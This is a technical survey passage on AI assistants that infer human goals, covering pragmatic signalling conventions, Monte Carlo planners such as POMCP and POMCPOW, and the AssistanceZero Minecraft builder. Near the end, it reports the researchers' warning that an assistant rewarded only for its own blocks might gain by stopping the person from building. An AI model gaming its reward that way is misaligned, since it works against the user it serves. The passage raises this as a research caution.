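The solutions contain signals that nobody programmed. In one game, the person wants either a sandwich or tomato soup, and both recipes need meat and bread. A person who wants soup starts with tomatoes. A person who wants a sandwich does nothing for a turn. This would waste a move when cooking alone, but here the robot can infer that the person wants a sandwich, because someone who wanted soup would have prepared tomatoes. In Malik and colleagues' simulations with three ingredients, pairs that used such signals always made the right recipe. Pairs failed up to half the time when the person ignored the robot and the robot took the person's actions literally.

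In an example from Fisac and colleagues, only the robot's interpretation changes. The robot believes the person wants salad, but the person wants soup and waits instead of adding spinach. A literal robot continues with the salad, while a pragmatic robot infers that a person who wanted salad would have added the spinach, so it switches to soup. In a version with four recipes and a fairly reliable simulated person, pragmatic robots with teaching humans succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 46% for literal robots with humans who ignored them. When the person's actions were very noisy, the rates fell to 29% and 24% because the actions gave little information.

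### One round of reasoning about each other

These planners are still too slow for a robot to use while it is working with someone. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify a class of games that a robot can solve with a much shorter calculation. In these games the human moves first at each step and the robot responds. The robot reasons through a chain of four players:

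- H0 is a human who pursues the goal as if working alone.
- R1 is a literal robot that assumes it is watching H0.
- H2 is a human who expects to work with R1 and chooses actions with R1's response in mind.
- R3 is a pragmatic robot that assumes it is working with H2.

R3 is the robot that acts, and the other three are models it uses in its calculation. Each move is valued as if the goal will be known from the next step on, as in QMDP.

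In their example game, a person and a robot build one of two shapes out of four blocks. Two blocks are already in place, one on top of the other. The low shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong block loses 1. The person places the third block and the robot places the fourth.

Let b be the robot's initial belief that the person wants the low shape. If H0 wants the low shape, the next block must go at the side. If H0 wants the tall shape, either position is equally good, so H0 chooses the side half the time. When R1 sees a block placed at the side, Bayes' rule therefore gives a new belief in the low shape of

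b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

This is the most R1 can learn from the move, even if it assumes that the person is perfectly rational. If b is 0.2, the belief rises only to 1/3.

If b is below 1/3, the new belief stays below 1/2, and a person who wants the low shape cannot get it. If the person places a block at the side, R1 still assigns the tall shape a higher probability and puts the last block on top. If the person places a block on top, R1 assigns the tall shape probability 1 and puts the last block at the side. Both cases produce the tall shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this robot incorrigible in the short term because no available human action can correct it. In this example, the robot can only place a block in one of the two positions, so it cannot wait for more evidence or ask.

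The ceiling doesn't apply to R3 because H2 has a reason to prefer one position even when both are equally good for the shape. Suppose again that b is 0.2, and that R1 usually makes the move it estimates is best but sometimes makes the other one. With moderate noise, R1 puts the last block at the side 34% of the time after a side placement and 88% of the time after a top placement. If H2 wants the tall shape, a side placement is worth 1.32 and a top placement is worth 1.76, because R1 is more likely to finish the shape correctly after the top placement. If H2 wants the low shape, the values are 0.68 for the side and −0.24 for the top. A perfectly rational H2 therefore places the block at the side only if the goal is the low shape. R3 interprets H2's move on this basis, so after a side placement it is certain that the goal is the low shape, however low the probability it gave that goal before.

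This argument depends on R1 sometimes making mistakes. If R1 always made its preferred move, both positions would be worth the same to H2 and the signal would disappear. The argument also depends on a reliable human. If R3 assumes that H2's choices are noisy, with β = 5, its belief in the low shape rises from 0.2 to 0.71 in this example, and it chooses correctly. With β = 1, its belief rises only to 0.31, and R3 builds the wrong shape, as the literal robot does.

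### When one step is enough

The one-step plan is exact if the game meets two conditions. First, no action can be the best choice for H2 under two different goals, so each goal has its own signals. Second, after H2 sends a signal, the pair must still be able to get as much reward as if the robot had known the goal from the start. The robot then learns the goal from one action, and the pair receives the highest reward that any strategy could achieve. In this case, the assumption that the goal will soon be known is correct because the human's action reveals it.

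The block game meets both conditions, but the office-supply problem does not, because making one of each to inform the robot can reduce the value of the person's own two items. The first condition also requires at least as many human actions as goals, so a person with ten actions can distinguish at most ten goals in one step.

The method also needs H0 to favor some actions over others, because it builds a convention by strengthening a tendency that H0 already has. In the folder example, H0 ignores the assistant and so has no reason to prefer either button. R1 therefore learns nothing from a press, H2 has no reason to prefer a button either, and R3 learns nothing. If H0 pressed the matching button 51% of the time, a noisy R1 would respond slightly differently to the two buttons. A perfectly rational H2 would then always press the matching one, and R3 could rely on that.

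Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's algorithm checks the two conditions and reports failure if either does not hold. Its running time is proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions available to each player, about the same as planning when the goal is known. Their experiments are calculations for the block game over a range of initial beliefs and levels of human reliability. As the modeled human became more reliable, the literal robot's belief leveled off at 2b / (1 + b), while the pragmatic robot's approached certainty. These results confirm the mathematics but don't show that people would send the signals.

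### Learning a code over many rounds

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study what happens if the human and assistant play the same game many times without agreeing on a code first. In each of T rounds, the human sees a goal, which may differ from the last one, and acts. The assistant sees that action and responds, and then both see the reward. The assistant of Laidlaw and colleagues never sees the reward. This difference is important because, in the folder example, an assistant that sees the reward could discover what the blue button means by fetching a few wrong folders.

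The researchers measure success by assistance regret, which is how far the pair's total reward falls short of a fraction of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. For their algorithms, that fraction is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. They guarantee that the total shortfall over T rounds grows no faster than about T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round shrinks at least as fast as about 1/T^(1/4). Reducing this bound on the average to a tenth takes about 10,000 times as many rounds.

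No efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction under a standard assumption in complexity theory (that RP is not equal to NP). To see why, suppose the user wants one of thousands of documents, many overlapping folders hold copies of them, and there are only ten buttons. The best code assigns the buttons to the ten folders that together contain the largest number of requested documents. Choosing those folders is the maximum coverage problem, and guaranteeing a solution better than 63% of the best is NP-hard. An efficient way to learn a better code would also solve that problem.

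The 63% is achievable because each new entry in the code helps less when the code already has many others, and good approximation methods exist for problems with such diminishing returns. As in Malik and colleagues' work, the planner only has to choose how the assistant will respond to each human action, because that determines the human's best action for each goal.

The human's algorithm uses past goals to plan for both players, rarely changes the plan, and follows the human's half of it. The assistant keeps a separate learner for each human action and adapts quickly when the meaning of an action changes. It needs to know only its own possible actions and the rewards it has received. If the two also share a codebook from the start, the human can announce each change of plan and spell out the new one, which improves the rate from T^(3/4) to about √T.

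These guarantees require the sequence of goals to be fixed in advance. With three goals and two signals, an adversary who chooses each goal after seeing the earlier rounds can force the pair to lose at least T/6 compared with the best fixed code. In practice, the human would also have to run a demanding optimization algorithm, so the results apply better to two cooperating programs than to a program working with a person.

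### Do people teach?

People change their behavior when they know that someone is learning from them. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments first presented in 2016. In one, some participants had to reach a goal on a grid, and others had to show a partner where it was. For the two goals where one route could be more informative than another, participants who were showing took the more informative route in an average of 1.82 of three trials, compared with 1.05 for those only doing the task. In a second experiment, participants crossed a grid where some tile colors were safe and others lost points. Those who were teaching went out of their way to walk on several safe colors, and sometimes looped back and forth over them.

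Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, accept that people sometimes teach but object to building robots that rely on it. They ask which mistake is worse: treating a teacher as someone who is just doing the task, or treating someone who is just doing the task as a teacher. The block game shows the difference. Suppose that b is 0.2 and that the person really does want the low shape 20% of the time. The pairs would then build the right shape this often:

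| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Human who acts as if alone | 80% | 60% |
| Human who teaches | 80% | 100% |

The pragmatic robot does worst with the first human because it takes a block placed at the side as proof that the goal is the low shape. When this human wants the tall shape, they place a block at the side half the time without intending to signal anything.

Milli and Dragan proved that the same ordering holds in every game where the players share a reward. The literal robot is by definition the best partner for a human who acts as if alone, so a pragmatic robot cannot do better with that human. A human who teaches a literal robot does at least as well with it as one who acts as if alone. A literal robot with a teacher therefore never does worse than a pragmatic robot with a human who isn't teaching.

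They then tested both robots on the data from the colored tiles. Even with participants who were trying to teach, the pragmatic robot identified the safe colors slightly less often than the literal one, though the difference was not significant. One reason is that the model of a teacher was the better fit for only 70% of these participants. But the pragmatic robot still beat the literal one in simulations where 70% of people taught, so real teachers must also differ from the model in other ways. Giving the robot a model that predicted people's actions better did not help; a model can be better at predicting actions and still be worse at inferring goals.

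A pilot study by Malik and colleagues was more encouraging. Twelve people cooked with two virtual robots, one pragmatic and one literal, and ten preferred the pragmatic one. The pragmatic robot was significantly more successful only when there were five possible recipes. The researchers had told participants which robot expected to be taught, which most users of a real assistant would not know. Even so, many participants said they had acted the same way with both.

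In simulations by Malik and colleagues, the human's behavior mattered more than the robot's model. When the human taught, pairs made the right recipe more than 90% of the time on average, and one of the literal robots succeeded every time if the teacher made no mistakes. When the human did not teach, the average was about 70% for rational humans and 40% for noisy ones. This supports Milli and Dragan's suggestion that designers should make robots easier to teach instead of making them expect more from their teachers.

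Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot gives people more control even if its model of them is wrong. In the block game, a person who has learned the convention can get either shape from any initial belief, while with a literal robot the low shape may be impossible to get. That is an advantage, but it doesn't answer Milli and Dragan's question of how well the robot does with the people it actually meets, some of whom will not know the convention.

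In these methods, the human sends information rather than gathering it, and the assistant need not ask. Malik and colleagues' planner could still choose to ask a question, because its plans depend on what the human does next. R3 has no reason to ask, because it chooses its action as if the goal will be known after the current step. In the folder example, if the user presses the matching button, the assistant avoids losing 1 by asking. But if the user presses a button at random, an assistant that trusts the signal will fetch the wrong folder half the time and earn 0 on average. It would earn 9 by asking, but it doesn't ask because it is already certain of the color.

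## Searching ahead with sampled goals

A planner has to look far enough ahead to value a question properly, but there are too many possible futures to check them all. Monte Carlo tree search simulates a sample of them and runs most of its simulations on the actions that have done well so far. *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* (Silver and Veness, 2010) adapted the method to problems with hidden states, in an algorithm called POMCP (partially observable Monte Carlo planning). *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) extended it to Bayes-adaptive MDPs, in an algorithm called BAMCP.

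### One tree for all the goals

The nodes of POMCP's search tree are histories, such as "asked, heard blue". For an assistant, each simulation has four steps:

1. Draw one goal from the current belief and keep it until the simulation ends.
2. Choose an action, use the human model to generate the response of a person with that goal, and move to the node for the resulting history. Repeat.
3. On reaching a history that is not yet in the tree, add it and finish the simulation with a simple rule, such as acting at random.
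4. Add up the reward under the drawn goal and include it in the running average at every node along the way.

At a node with history h, the search picks the action with the highest value of

V(h, a) + c √( log N(h) / N(h, a) )

V(h, a) is the average reward so far after taking action a at node h, N(h) is the number of visits to the node, and N(h, a) is the number of times the search has tried a there. The second term is a bonus for rarely tried actions, and the constant c sets its size. The bonus affects only the simulations. When time runs out, the assistant takes the action with the highest average reward, so it asks a real question only if asking earned more in simulation than the other actions did.

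Each node in the tree ends up with the right mix of goals, even though the search never applies Bayes' rule there. Suppose 1,000 simulations begin by asking the mumbling user, whose answer the assistant hears correctly 80% of the time. About 600 of them have a blue goal and 400 a red one. The assistant hears "blue" in about 480 of the blue simulations and 80 of the red ones, so the share of blue goals at the node "asked, heard blue" is 480/560, or 0.86, the same as Bayes' rule gives.

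The same argument works at any depth. If the goals at a node occur in proportion to b(θ), and a person with goal θ gives response o with probability P(o | θ), then the goals that continue to the next node occur in proportion to b(θ) P(o | θ), which is the Bayes update. Guez and colleagues prove this by induction, assuming that the search chooses each action without using the drawn goal. A search that used the drawn goal would fetch blue in the blue simulations and red in the red ones, earning 10 every time, so asking a question would appear to have no value.

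Because the simulations sample goals in the right proportions, their averages approach the true values as the number of simulations grows, including the value of the information gained from an answer. Sampling the goal only at the start of each simulation also reduces computation. *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) estimates a saving of a factor of about T for simulations that are T steps long, because the alternative draws a new sample from an updated belief at every step. Guez and colleagues reduced computation further by sampling only the unknowns that a simulation used, which made their planner 35 times faster on a maze.

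### The folders in simulation

With truthful answers, fetching blue scores 10 in about 600 of 1,000 simulations and −10 in the rest, so it averages about 2. The first time asking leads to the answer "blue" in a simulation, the search adds a node for that history and chooses the remaining actions at random. These random actions are equally likely to fetch either folder and lose about 0.55 on pointless questions and waits. Counting the original question as well, asking scores about −1.55. On the next four visits to the node, the search tries each action once, including fetching the red folder, so asking still averages about −1.55 after five visits to the node for each answer.

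The search then begins to favor fetching blue at the "blue" node, because every simulation there has a blue goal and fetching blue has always earned 10. Each simulation that asks and then fetches blue contributes a return of 9 to the average for asking. Six of these raise that average above 2, and with more simulations it approaches 9. The node reached by waiting still contains both goals in their original proportions, so the best action there is to ask, and the value of waiting approaches 8.9.

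Now suppose the search builds a separate tree for each drawn goal and averages the results. In a tree that contains only the blue goal, fetching blue earns 10, waiting first earns 9.9 and asking first earns 9. Asking only lowers the reward, because the answer cannot change any decision. The tree for the red goal is the same with the colors swapped. Averaging the two trees gives QMDP's scores, in which waiting scores higher than asking, so the assistant waits forever. An answer has value only when simulations with different goals reach the same node and must share a decision there.

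### Early results

RockSample, a standard test for such planners, resembles the folder problem. A robot crosses a grid and earns 10 for sampling a good rock and loses 10 for sampling a bad one. It can check rocks from a distance, but its sensor is less reliable for rocks farther away. With 11 rocks and about 250,000 states, POMCP scored 20.0 using one second of computation per move. The best earlier planner scored 21.6 after about 1,000 seconds of advance computation. With 15 rocks and over 7 million states, the earlier planners could not run. POMCP scored 15.3, about twice the score of a method that ran simulations without building a tree. Silver and Veness had given both of these methods hints about which rocks to prefer.

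POMCP also played a version of Pac-Man with about 10^56 states, in which the player cannot see the whole maze. It scored over 300 points with hints and 260 without them, while simulations without a tree scored 230 with hints and 130 without. In the game Battleship, the tree helped only a little, because different shots had similar values and the results of individual simulations varied widely.

BAMCP outperformed earlier methods on all four of its standard tests. In a maze with 264 states, it scored 965, while the best earlier score was 818. Guez and colleagues also ran it on an infinite grid where each row and column had its own hidden tendency to contain rewards. BAMCP earned less when its prior swapped the settings for rows and columns. An assistant would have the same weakness, since its simulations are only as accurate as its model of the human and its initial belief about goals.

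### Planning in advance, or with fewer futures

The planner that needed 1,000 seconds was SARSOP, which works out a policy before the task begins. Kurniawati, Hsu and Lee (2008), in *SARSOP*, store each plan as a list of values, one for each hidden state. In the folder example, the plan "fetch blue" has the values 10 and −10 for the blue and red goals, "fetch red" has −10 and 10, and "ask, then fetch" has 9 and 9. If the probability of blue is p, the best achievable value is

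V(p) = max( 20p − 10, 10 − 20p, 9 )

Three plans cover every possible belief. Larger problems have far too many plans to store, so SARSOP keeps only those that are best at the beliefs it has sampled. It tries to sample the beliefs that an optimal policy would reach, and there may be few of them. With the mumbling user, the probability of blue takes five values under the optimal policy: 0.09, 0.27, 0.6, 0.86 and 0.96.

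Nobody knows which beliefs matter until they have the solution. Kurniawati and colleagues cite a proof that finding a nearly optimal policy is NP-hard even when the set of relevant beliefs is small, although it becomes easy given points that cover the set. SARSOP starts with guesses about which beliefs matter and improves them using upper and lower bounds on the value. It discards everything outside the sampled region, so its policy may be poor if the assistant starts from a very different belief.

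SARSOP accounts for the value of information. In one test, an underwater vehicle could determine its position only along the top and bottom edges of a map, and rocks lay near its destination. The best policy was to travel diagonally to an edge first. Planning as if the position were known favored a shorter but more dangerous horizontal route. SARSOP found a good policy in 72 seconds, while a leading earlier solver took 720 seconds.

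DESPOT (Ye, Somani and colleagues, 2016), like POMCP, plans during the task. It draws a fixed number of scenarios, usually 500, each consisting of a starting state and a list of random numbers that determines the outcome of every later chance event. Its search tree contains all possible actions but only the observations that occur in some scenario. With ten actions and ten observations over ten steps, 500 scenarios cut the 10^20 possible histories to at most about 5 × 10^12. DESPOT then searches only the promising parts of the tree.

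All the scenarios share this tree, so the planner has to choose actions that do well across them, and asking questions is still useful. Ye and colleagues contrast this with hindsight optimization, which solves each scenario in a separate tree.

With few scenarios, a complicated plan may look good only because it suits the sample. DESPOT therefore subtracts a penalty λ for every decision point in a plan, which discourages plans that respond differently to different answers. In the folder example, asking and then fetching the right color has two more decision points than fetching blue immediately and earns 7 more, so the assistant stops asking if λ is above 3.5. Ye and colleagues tuned λ separately for each task, choosing among values from 0 to 10. With λ at 10, the assistant in the folder example would fetch blue without asking.

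### When every answer is unique

POMCP can learn from an observation only if many simulations receive the same one. If the observation is a continuous measurement, such as a sound recording or a distance, no two simulations produce exactly the same value. Every simulation then starts a new branch, and the tree never gets deeper than one step.

A common remedy is progressive widening, which limits a node with N visits to kN^α branches, where k and α are constants and α is small. Once a node reaches this limit, the search reuses an observation from an earlier simulation. *Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces* (Sunberg and Kochenderfer, 2017) showed that this simple remedy makes the planner stop gathering information.

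Suppose the assistant receives the mumbling user's answer as a sound recording. One simulation draws the blue goal and generates a recording, and the search stores the blue goal at the node for that recording. A later simulation draws the red goal, asks, and gets the same recording because there is no room for a new branch. The search then continues with the only goal stored at that node, which is blue. The simulation has changed from red to blue, so fetching blue earns 10. This happens at every node because each stores only the goal that created it. Asking therefore scores 9, although with this user it is worth at most 5.9. If waiting produces a recording of background noise, that recording also appears to reveal the goal, and waiting scores 9.9.

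These are QMDP's scores again. Sunberg and Kochenderfer proved, for a slightly modified version of the algorithm, that after n simulations with a maximum depth of d, the estimated value of each action differs from its QMDP value by at most

C / n^(1/(10d − 7))

for some constant C, with a probability that rapidly approaches 1. More computation therefore takes the planner closer to the wrong answer. This failure is easy to miss because the program still builds a deep tree and appears to be considering many possible answers.

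Their fix, POMCPOW, lets each simulation keep its own goal when it reuses an observation. The search adds that goal to the node, weighted by the probability of the observation under that goal, and then continues with a goal drawn according to the weights. Suppose a recording is four times as likely from a user who wants blue as from one who wants red. If 60% of simulations have blue goals with a relative weight of 0.8, and 40% have red goals with a weight of 0.2, blue gets 0.86 of the total weight, which is the correct probability given the recording. But the designer has to supply a formula for the probability of each observation, whereas POMCP needs only a simulator that can generate observations.

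Two tests show how much this matters. In Light Dark, an agent on a number line earns 100 for stopping at zero and loses 100 for stopping anywhere else. It can read its position accurately only near 10, so it should go there first. In Sub Hunt, a submarine can find its target with a sonar ping, but the ping alerts the target and lowers the chance of a hit to 60%. The average scores over 1,000 simulations were:

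| | Light Dark | Sub Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| QMDP | −6.4 | 28.0 |
| POMCP with simple widening | −7.3 | 28.3 |
| DESPOT | −6.8 | 26.8 |
| POMCPOW | 56.1 | 69.2 |

In a highway test where a car could learn about other drivers just by watching them, DESPOT scored 36.0 and POMCPOW 30.9. No action was worth taking only for its information, so searching deeper mattered more than representing beliefs accurately. Sunberg and Kochenderfer did not prove POMCPOW's theoretical properties, but *Voronoi Progressive Widening* (2020) presents a related solver that provably converges in continuous problems.

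Free-text answers pose nearly the same problem. The theorem does not strictly apply, because there are finitely many texts of a given length and answers would eventually repeat. But if a typical reply has 20 words and a language model simulating the user has ten reasonable choices for each word, there are 10^20 possible replies, and a search with a million simulations will almost never sample the same one twice. A planner that counts different wordings as different observations will then treat any reply as revealing the goal, even a reply to a useless question.

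One solution is to group replies by meaning, for example into "blue", "red" and "unclear", or to ask a multiple-choice question. Grouping can lose information, but it doesn't make the planner overconfident as long as the planner treats each group as a single observation. It works best when the possible answers are simple. In Light Dark, where an observation is a single number, POMCP with grouped observations scored 61.1 and beat POMCPOW. In Sub Hunt, where an observation is eight numbers, it scored 28.0, no better than QMDP. The other solution is to weight goals as POMCPOW does. A language model can supply the weights because it assigns a probability to any reply given a description of the goal. Those probabilities may not match how real users write, though.

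### Questions that pay off late

*Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2018) notes that BAMCP is Bayes-optimal only in the limit of infinitely many simulations, but a real assistant has perhaps a second to decide. In the folder example, asking looked worse than guessing until the search had simulated the question more than ten times, even though the answer helps on the next step.

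Suppose instead that an assistant can choose among 100 questions, and that one of them is useful only if two particular questions follow it in order. A simulation that continues at random will ask those two in order about once in 10,000 attempts. Until that happens, the first question looks like a waste of time, so the search rarely tries it and is even less likely to discover its value. The bonus for rarely tried actions guarantees that the search will eventually discover it, but in the worst case the time needed grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. Ye and colleagues found a failure of this kind in Bridge Crossing, a problem with only ten states, where POMCP scored −20 while DESPOT and two older planners all scored −7.4.

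Search is also slow to distinguish options of nearly equal value. After the mumbling user's first "blue", asking again is worth only about 0.11 more than fetching blue. Individual fetches earn either 10 or −10, so the typical error in their average shrinks to the size of that gap only after about 4,000 simulations. Guez and colleagues saw the same slow convergence when they compared BAMCP with known optimal decisions. Choosing the wrong one of two nearly equal options loses little reward, but missing a valuable sequence of questions can lose much more.

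Better rules for finishing simulations help with both problems. For example, a rule of fetching whichever color the user has named more often would show the value of a question on the first visit. But to write such a rule, the designer has to know in advance how an assistant should use the answers.

### Advising a user with unknown biases

*Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2022) uses this kind of search for an assistant that suggests actions and leaves the decision to the user. BAMCP assumes a known reward and uncertainty about how the world works. But the paper's version draws both a goal and a set of biases at the start of each simulation, and calculates the reward from the drawn goal.

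In their human model, the user first picks an action a, usually a good one, and then compares it with the suggestion a′. The probability of switching is

1 / (1 + exp(−β (Q(a′) − Q(a))))

where a higher β means a more reliable choice. Q is the value of each action as the user sees it, which is where the biases come in. Suppose a tourist rejects a museum two kilometers away. The tourist may dislike museums, or may be unwilling to make large changes to the plan. Suggesting a similar museum around the corner would help to tell these apart.

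In De Peuter and Kaski's main experiment, simulated users planned day trips by choosing from 100 places. About half of the users refused to consider adding any place more than 500 meters from their current route. The experiment compared an assistant that only gave advice with systems that first learned what the user wanted, by watching or by asking for comparisons, and then planned the trip themselves. It also included a system that planned by default but could hand a decision back to the user when it was unsure. Over 75 runs, users who received advice had significantly better trips than all the others from the 18th interaction onward. When the assistant could also change the plan directly, its lead began at the 8th interaction, but users could no longer block a bad change.

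The second experiment involved managing stocks of three products for 50 steps, with simulated users who over- or underestimated demand. The average rewards over 20 runs were:

| | Reward |
|---|---|
| No assistance | 123.7 |
| Acts for the user, returns control when unsure | 163.1 |
| Watches first, then takes over | 165.6 |
| Gives advice and can also act | 175.0 |
| Gives advice only | 185.5 |
| Acts for the user, knows the goal | 187.6 |

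Inferring the biases helped in both problems. Assistants that assumed every trip planner had the 500-meter limit, or that none did, gave significantly worse help after 11 interactions.

The results are weaker evidence that the assistant planned to gather information. In the day-trip experiment, it ran 750,000 simulations per decision but looked only two suggestions ahead, so it counted the benefit of learning from a response only for the next suggestion. De Peuter and Kaski also found that it knew only slightly more about the user than the competing systems did. They attribute more of its advantage to users ignoring bad suggestions. That makes the task similar to the helper-action problems of Fern and colleagues, where a wrong offer does little harm and greedy help is nearly optimal. All the users were simulated using the same behavior model that the assistant used to interpret them.

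Ignored advice may do more harm with real people. Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, model a user who pays less attention after each piece of unnecessary advice. The assistant doesn't know how engaged the user is, and it searches ahead over possible levels of engagement instead of possible goals. It learned to stay silent during familiar tasks so that the user would still listen during unfamiliar ones. In a simulation of 100 decisions, the user was right 91% of the time with this assistant, 85% with one that always gave advice and 77% with none. In a wider set of simulations with the same settings, its lead over constant advice was only three percentage points. When the user often made mistakes on familiar tasks too, the best policy was to give advice every time. The researchers have not yet tested whether people's attention falls in this way.

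## AssistanceZero: a building assistant in Minecraft

POMCP starts each simulation by drawing a goal that fits everything the person has done so far. This fails when the goal is a whole house, because after a few dozen blocks almost none of the houses drawn at the start would still fit. Laidlaw and colleagues instead trained a neural network to predict the house and built a search that uses its predictions. They named the system AssistanceZero after AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. AlphaZero also searches a tree of possible futures, but it is given the rules and what counts as a win. An assistant isn't given how the person will respond or which outcome they want, so the network has to predict both.

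### The building game

A person and an assistant build a house together in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with cubes. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, and each position holds either air or one of nine kinds of block. At each step, each player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. A player has over 20,000 possible actions, counting every choice of position and block, although most are out of reach or invalid at any moment. The person sees the finished house as a transparent blueprint, but the assistant sees only the world and the person's actions in it, and the two cannot talk.

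The houses come from an earlier study in which people built any house they liked. Laidlaw and colleagues shrank the larger ones to fit and set some aside to test every assistant on houses it had never seen. With more than 10^400 possible goals, an assistant has a chance of guessing what someone wants only because houses are regular. For example, someone who marks out a rectangle on the ground probably wants a foundation inside it.

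Let d(s, θ) be the smallest number of place and break actions that would turn the current state s into the goal house θ. The reward for a step that leads to s′ is

R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ)

A correct block therefore earns 1 and an incorrect one loses 1. (The paper's formula reverses the two terms, which would reward mistakes, but its text gives these signs.) Suppose a block belongs at some position with probability p, and the position should otherwise stay empty. Placing the block earns 2p − 1 on average, so the expected immediate reward is positive if p is above one half. A wrong guess does little harm, because breaking the block earns the point back.

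Finishing the house earns the same total reward before discounting, whoever places the blocks. Help is valuable because rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.95 per step, so a correct block placed now is worth about twice as much as one placed 14 steps later.

### What the network learns

The network takes in the history h of both players' actions and produces four outputs:

- **Goal:** the probability of each kind of block at each position in the finished house.
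- **Human action:** the probability of each action the person might take next.
- **Value:** the discounted reward that the pair can still expect.
- **Policy:** a probability for each assistant action, which tells the search where to look first.

The goal output is the assistant's belief about the house. It consists of 11,000 numbers, ten for each of 1,100 positions, instead of one for each possible house. These numbers don't capture how the positions depend on each other. If a house is equally likely to be all stone or all wood, the network gives every wall position a 50% chance of each, just as it would for a random mixture. Once the person places a stone block, the network can account for the dependence by raising the probability of stone everywhere, because its history now includes that block.

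Training alternates between playing games with a simulated person and adjusting the network to reduce a loss with five terms:

L = λ₁ KL(search ‖ policy) + λ₂ (value − actual reward to come)² − λ₃ log p(θ | h) + λ₄ KL(p(θ | h) ‖ p_old(θ | h)) − λ₅ log p(a_H | h)

KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another, a_H is the person's action, and the λs are weights. The λ₁ term trains the policy to copy the search's choices, and the λ₂ term trains the value estimate on the rewards that followed. The λ₅ term trains the network to predict the simulated person's actions.

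The λ₃ term trains the network's belief about the goal. The program picks the house for each training game, so it can penalize the network for giving that house a low probability. On average, this penalty is smallest when the network's probabilities match how often each possibility is true given the history, so the network can learn from examples the probabilities that Bayes' rule would give, without applying the rule. In the folder example, 86% of the training games in which the assistant heard a mumbled "blue" would have a blue goal, so the best prediction after that history is 0.86.

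The λ₄ term penalizes goal predictions that move far from those the network made when it first played the game. Laidlaw and colleagues added it because the network was overfitting to the houses it had seen most recently. Without it, the assistant built 18% of the house instead of 25%, although the margins of error overlap. Removing the network's memory of earlier steps had a much clearer effect, as the assistant then built nothing useful.

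### How the search uses the predictions

AssistanceZero runs 100 simulations for each decision during training. Each simulation has four steps:

1. At the node for history h, choose the assistant action a with the highest value of Q(h, a) + c π(a | h) √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a)). Q is the average value so far, π is the network's policy, and N counts visits.
2. Draw a human action from the network's predictions. Add both actions to the history, which gives h′.
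3. Use the goal predictions for h′ to calculate the average reward for the step, Σ p(θ | h′) R(s, a_H, a; θ), summed over goals.
4. Repeat until the simulation reaches a new node. Take the network's value estimate there and use it to update the averages along the path.

As in POMCP, the formula in step 1 gives a bonus to rarely tried actions. Here the bonus is larger for actions to which the policy assigns higher probability, since a hundred simulations are too few to try each of 20,000 actions even once.

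AssistanceZero draws a human action first and then updates its belief about the goal, while POMCP draws a goal first. If the predictions are accurate, both methods estimate the value defined by the Bellman equation over beliefs. AssistanceZero averages only the current step's reward over the possible goals, whereas QMDP averages the whole future. AssistanceZero's search therefore cannot plan differently for each goal until a simulated human action provides evidence that separates those goals.

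The reward calculation also has to treat the two players' blocks differently. Suppose the network gives a 30% chance that a block belongs at some position, and the position should otherwise stay empty. If the assistant places the block, the average reward is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. If the simulated person places it, that is strong evidence that it belongs there, which might raise the probability to 95% and the average reward to 0.9. The assistant's own action gives no evidence about the goal, so the program scores it using the belief from before the person's move. This gives the same result on average and removes some of the randomness from sampling the human action.

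### Why ordinary reinforcement learning failed

The comparison method was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning that makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected. It doesn't plan ahead. Laidlaw and colleagues tested each assistant on 1,000 games with a simulated person who had learned by imitating real players:

| | House completed | Human place and break actions | Share built by assistant |
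|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, no search during the test | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

The researchers attribute PPO's failure to noise in the reward. The assistant shares the reward for the person's actions, though it has little control over them, and even sensible guesses about the house are sometimes wrong. Games of up to 1,500 steps add more noise. Early in training, the clearest pattern is that placing and breaking blocks tends to lose points, so PPO learns to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero trained for longer, about 8.2 million steps compared with 4.9 million, but PPO had already stopped doing much by then.

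They also suggest that PPO struggles because it must learn to predict the house and act on the prediction at the same time. But when they trained the best version of PPO to predict the house as well, its share of the building work fell from 7.2% to 2.8%. This complicates the explanation, since learning to predict the goal was evidently not enough. In AssistanceZero, the search uses the prediction to calculate what each action is worth on average, so the policy does not have to learn this from individual successes and failures.

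The best version of PPO reached 7.2% only with a changed reward that counted the assistant's own blocks and ignored the person's. Without the change, PPO assistants either wandered around or kept placing and breaking the same block. But Laidlaw and colleagues warn that the changed reward no longer matches the assistance game and could be dangerous. An assistant that gets credit only for its own blocks may gain by stopping the person from building, so that it can place those blocks itself.

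Search made little difference after training. The assistant built 27.0% of the house with 20 simulations per decision, about as many as a graphics card from 2017 could run in real time, and 27.3% using the policy alone. Search helped during training by giving the policy good choices to copy. The trained assistant can therefore act without planning, but it then relies on what it learned in training and does not calculate the value of new information.

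### Choosing a simulated person

An assistant trained in simulation learns to interpret the simulated person, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models. Two, trained with PPO and AlphaZero, tried to build the house as well as possible. Three imitated real players, using data from only 18 games by five people. These people built alone in half the games and had help from an experienced player in the other half. One model learned from the solo games, one from the assisted games and one from both.

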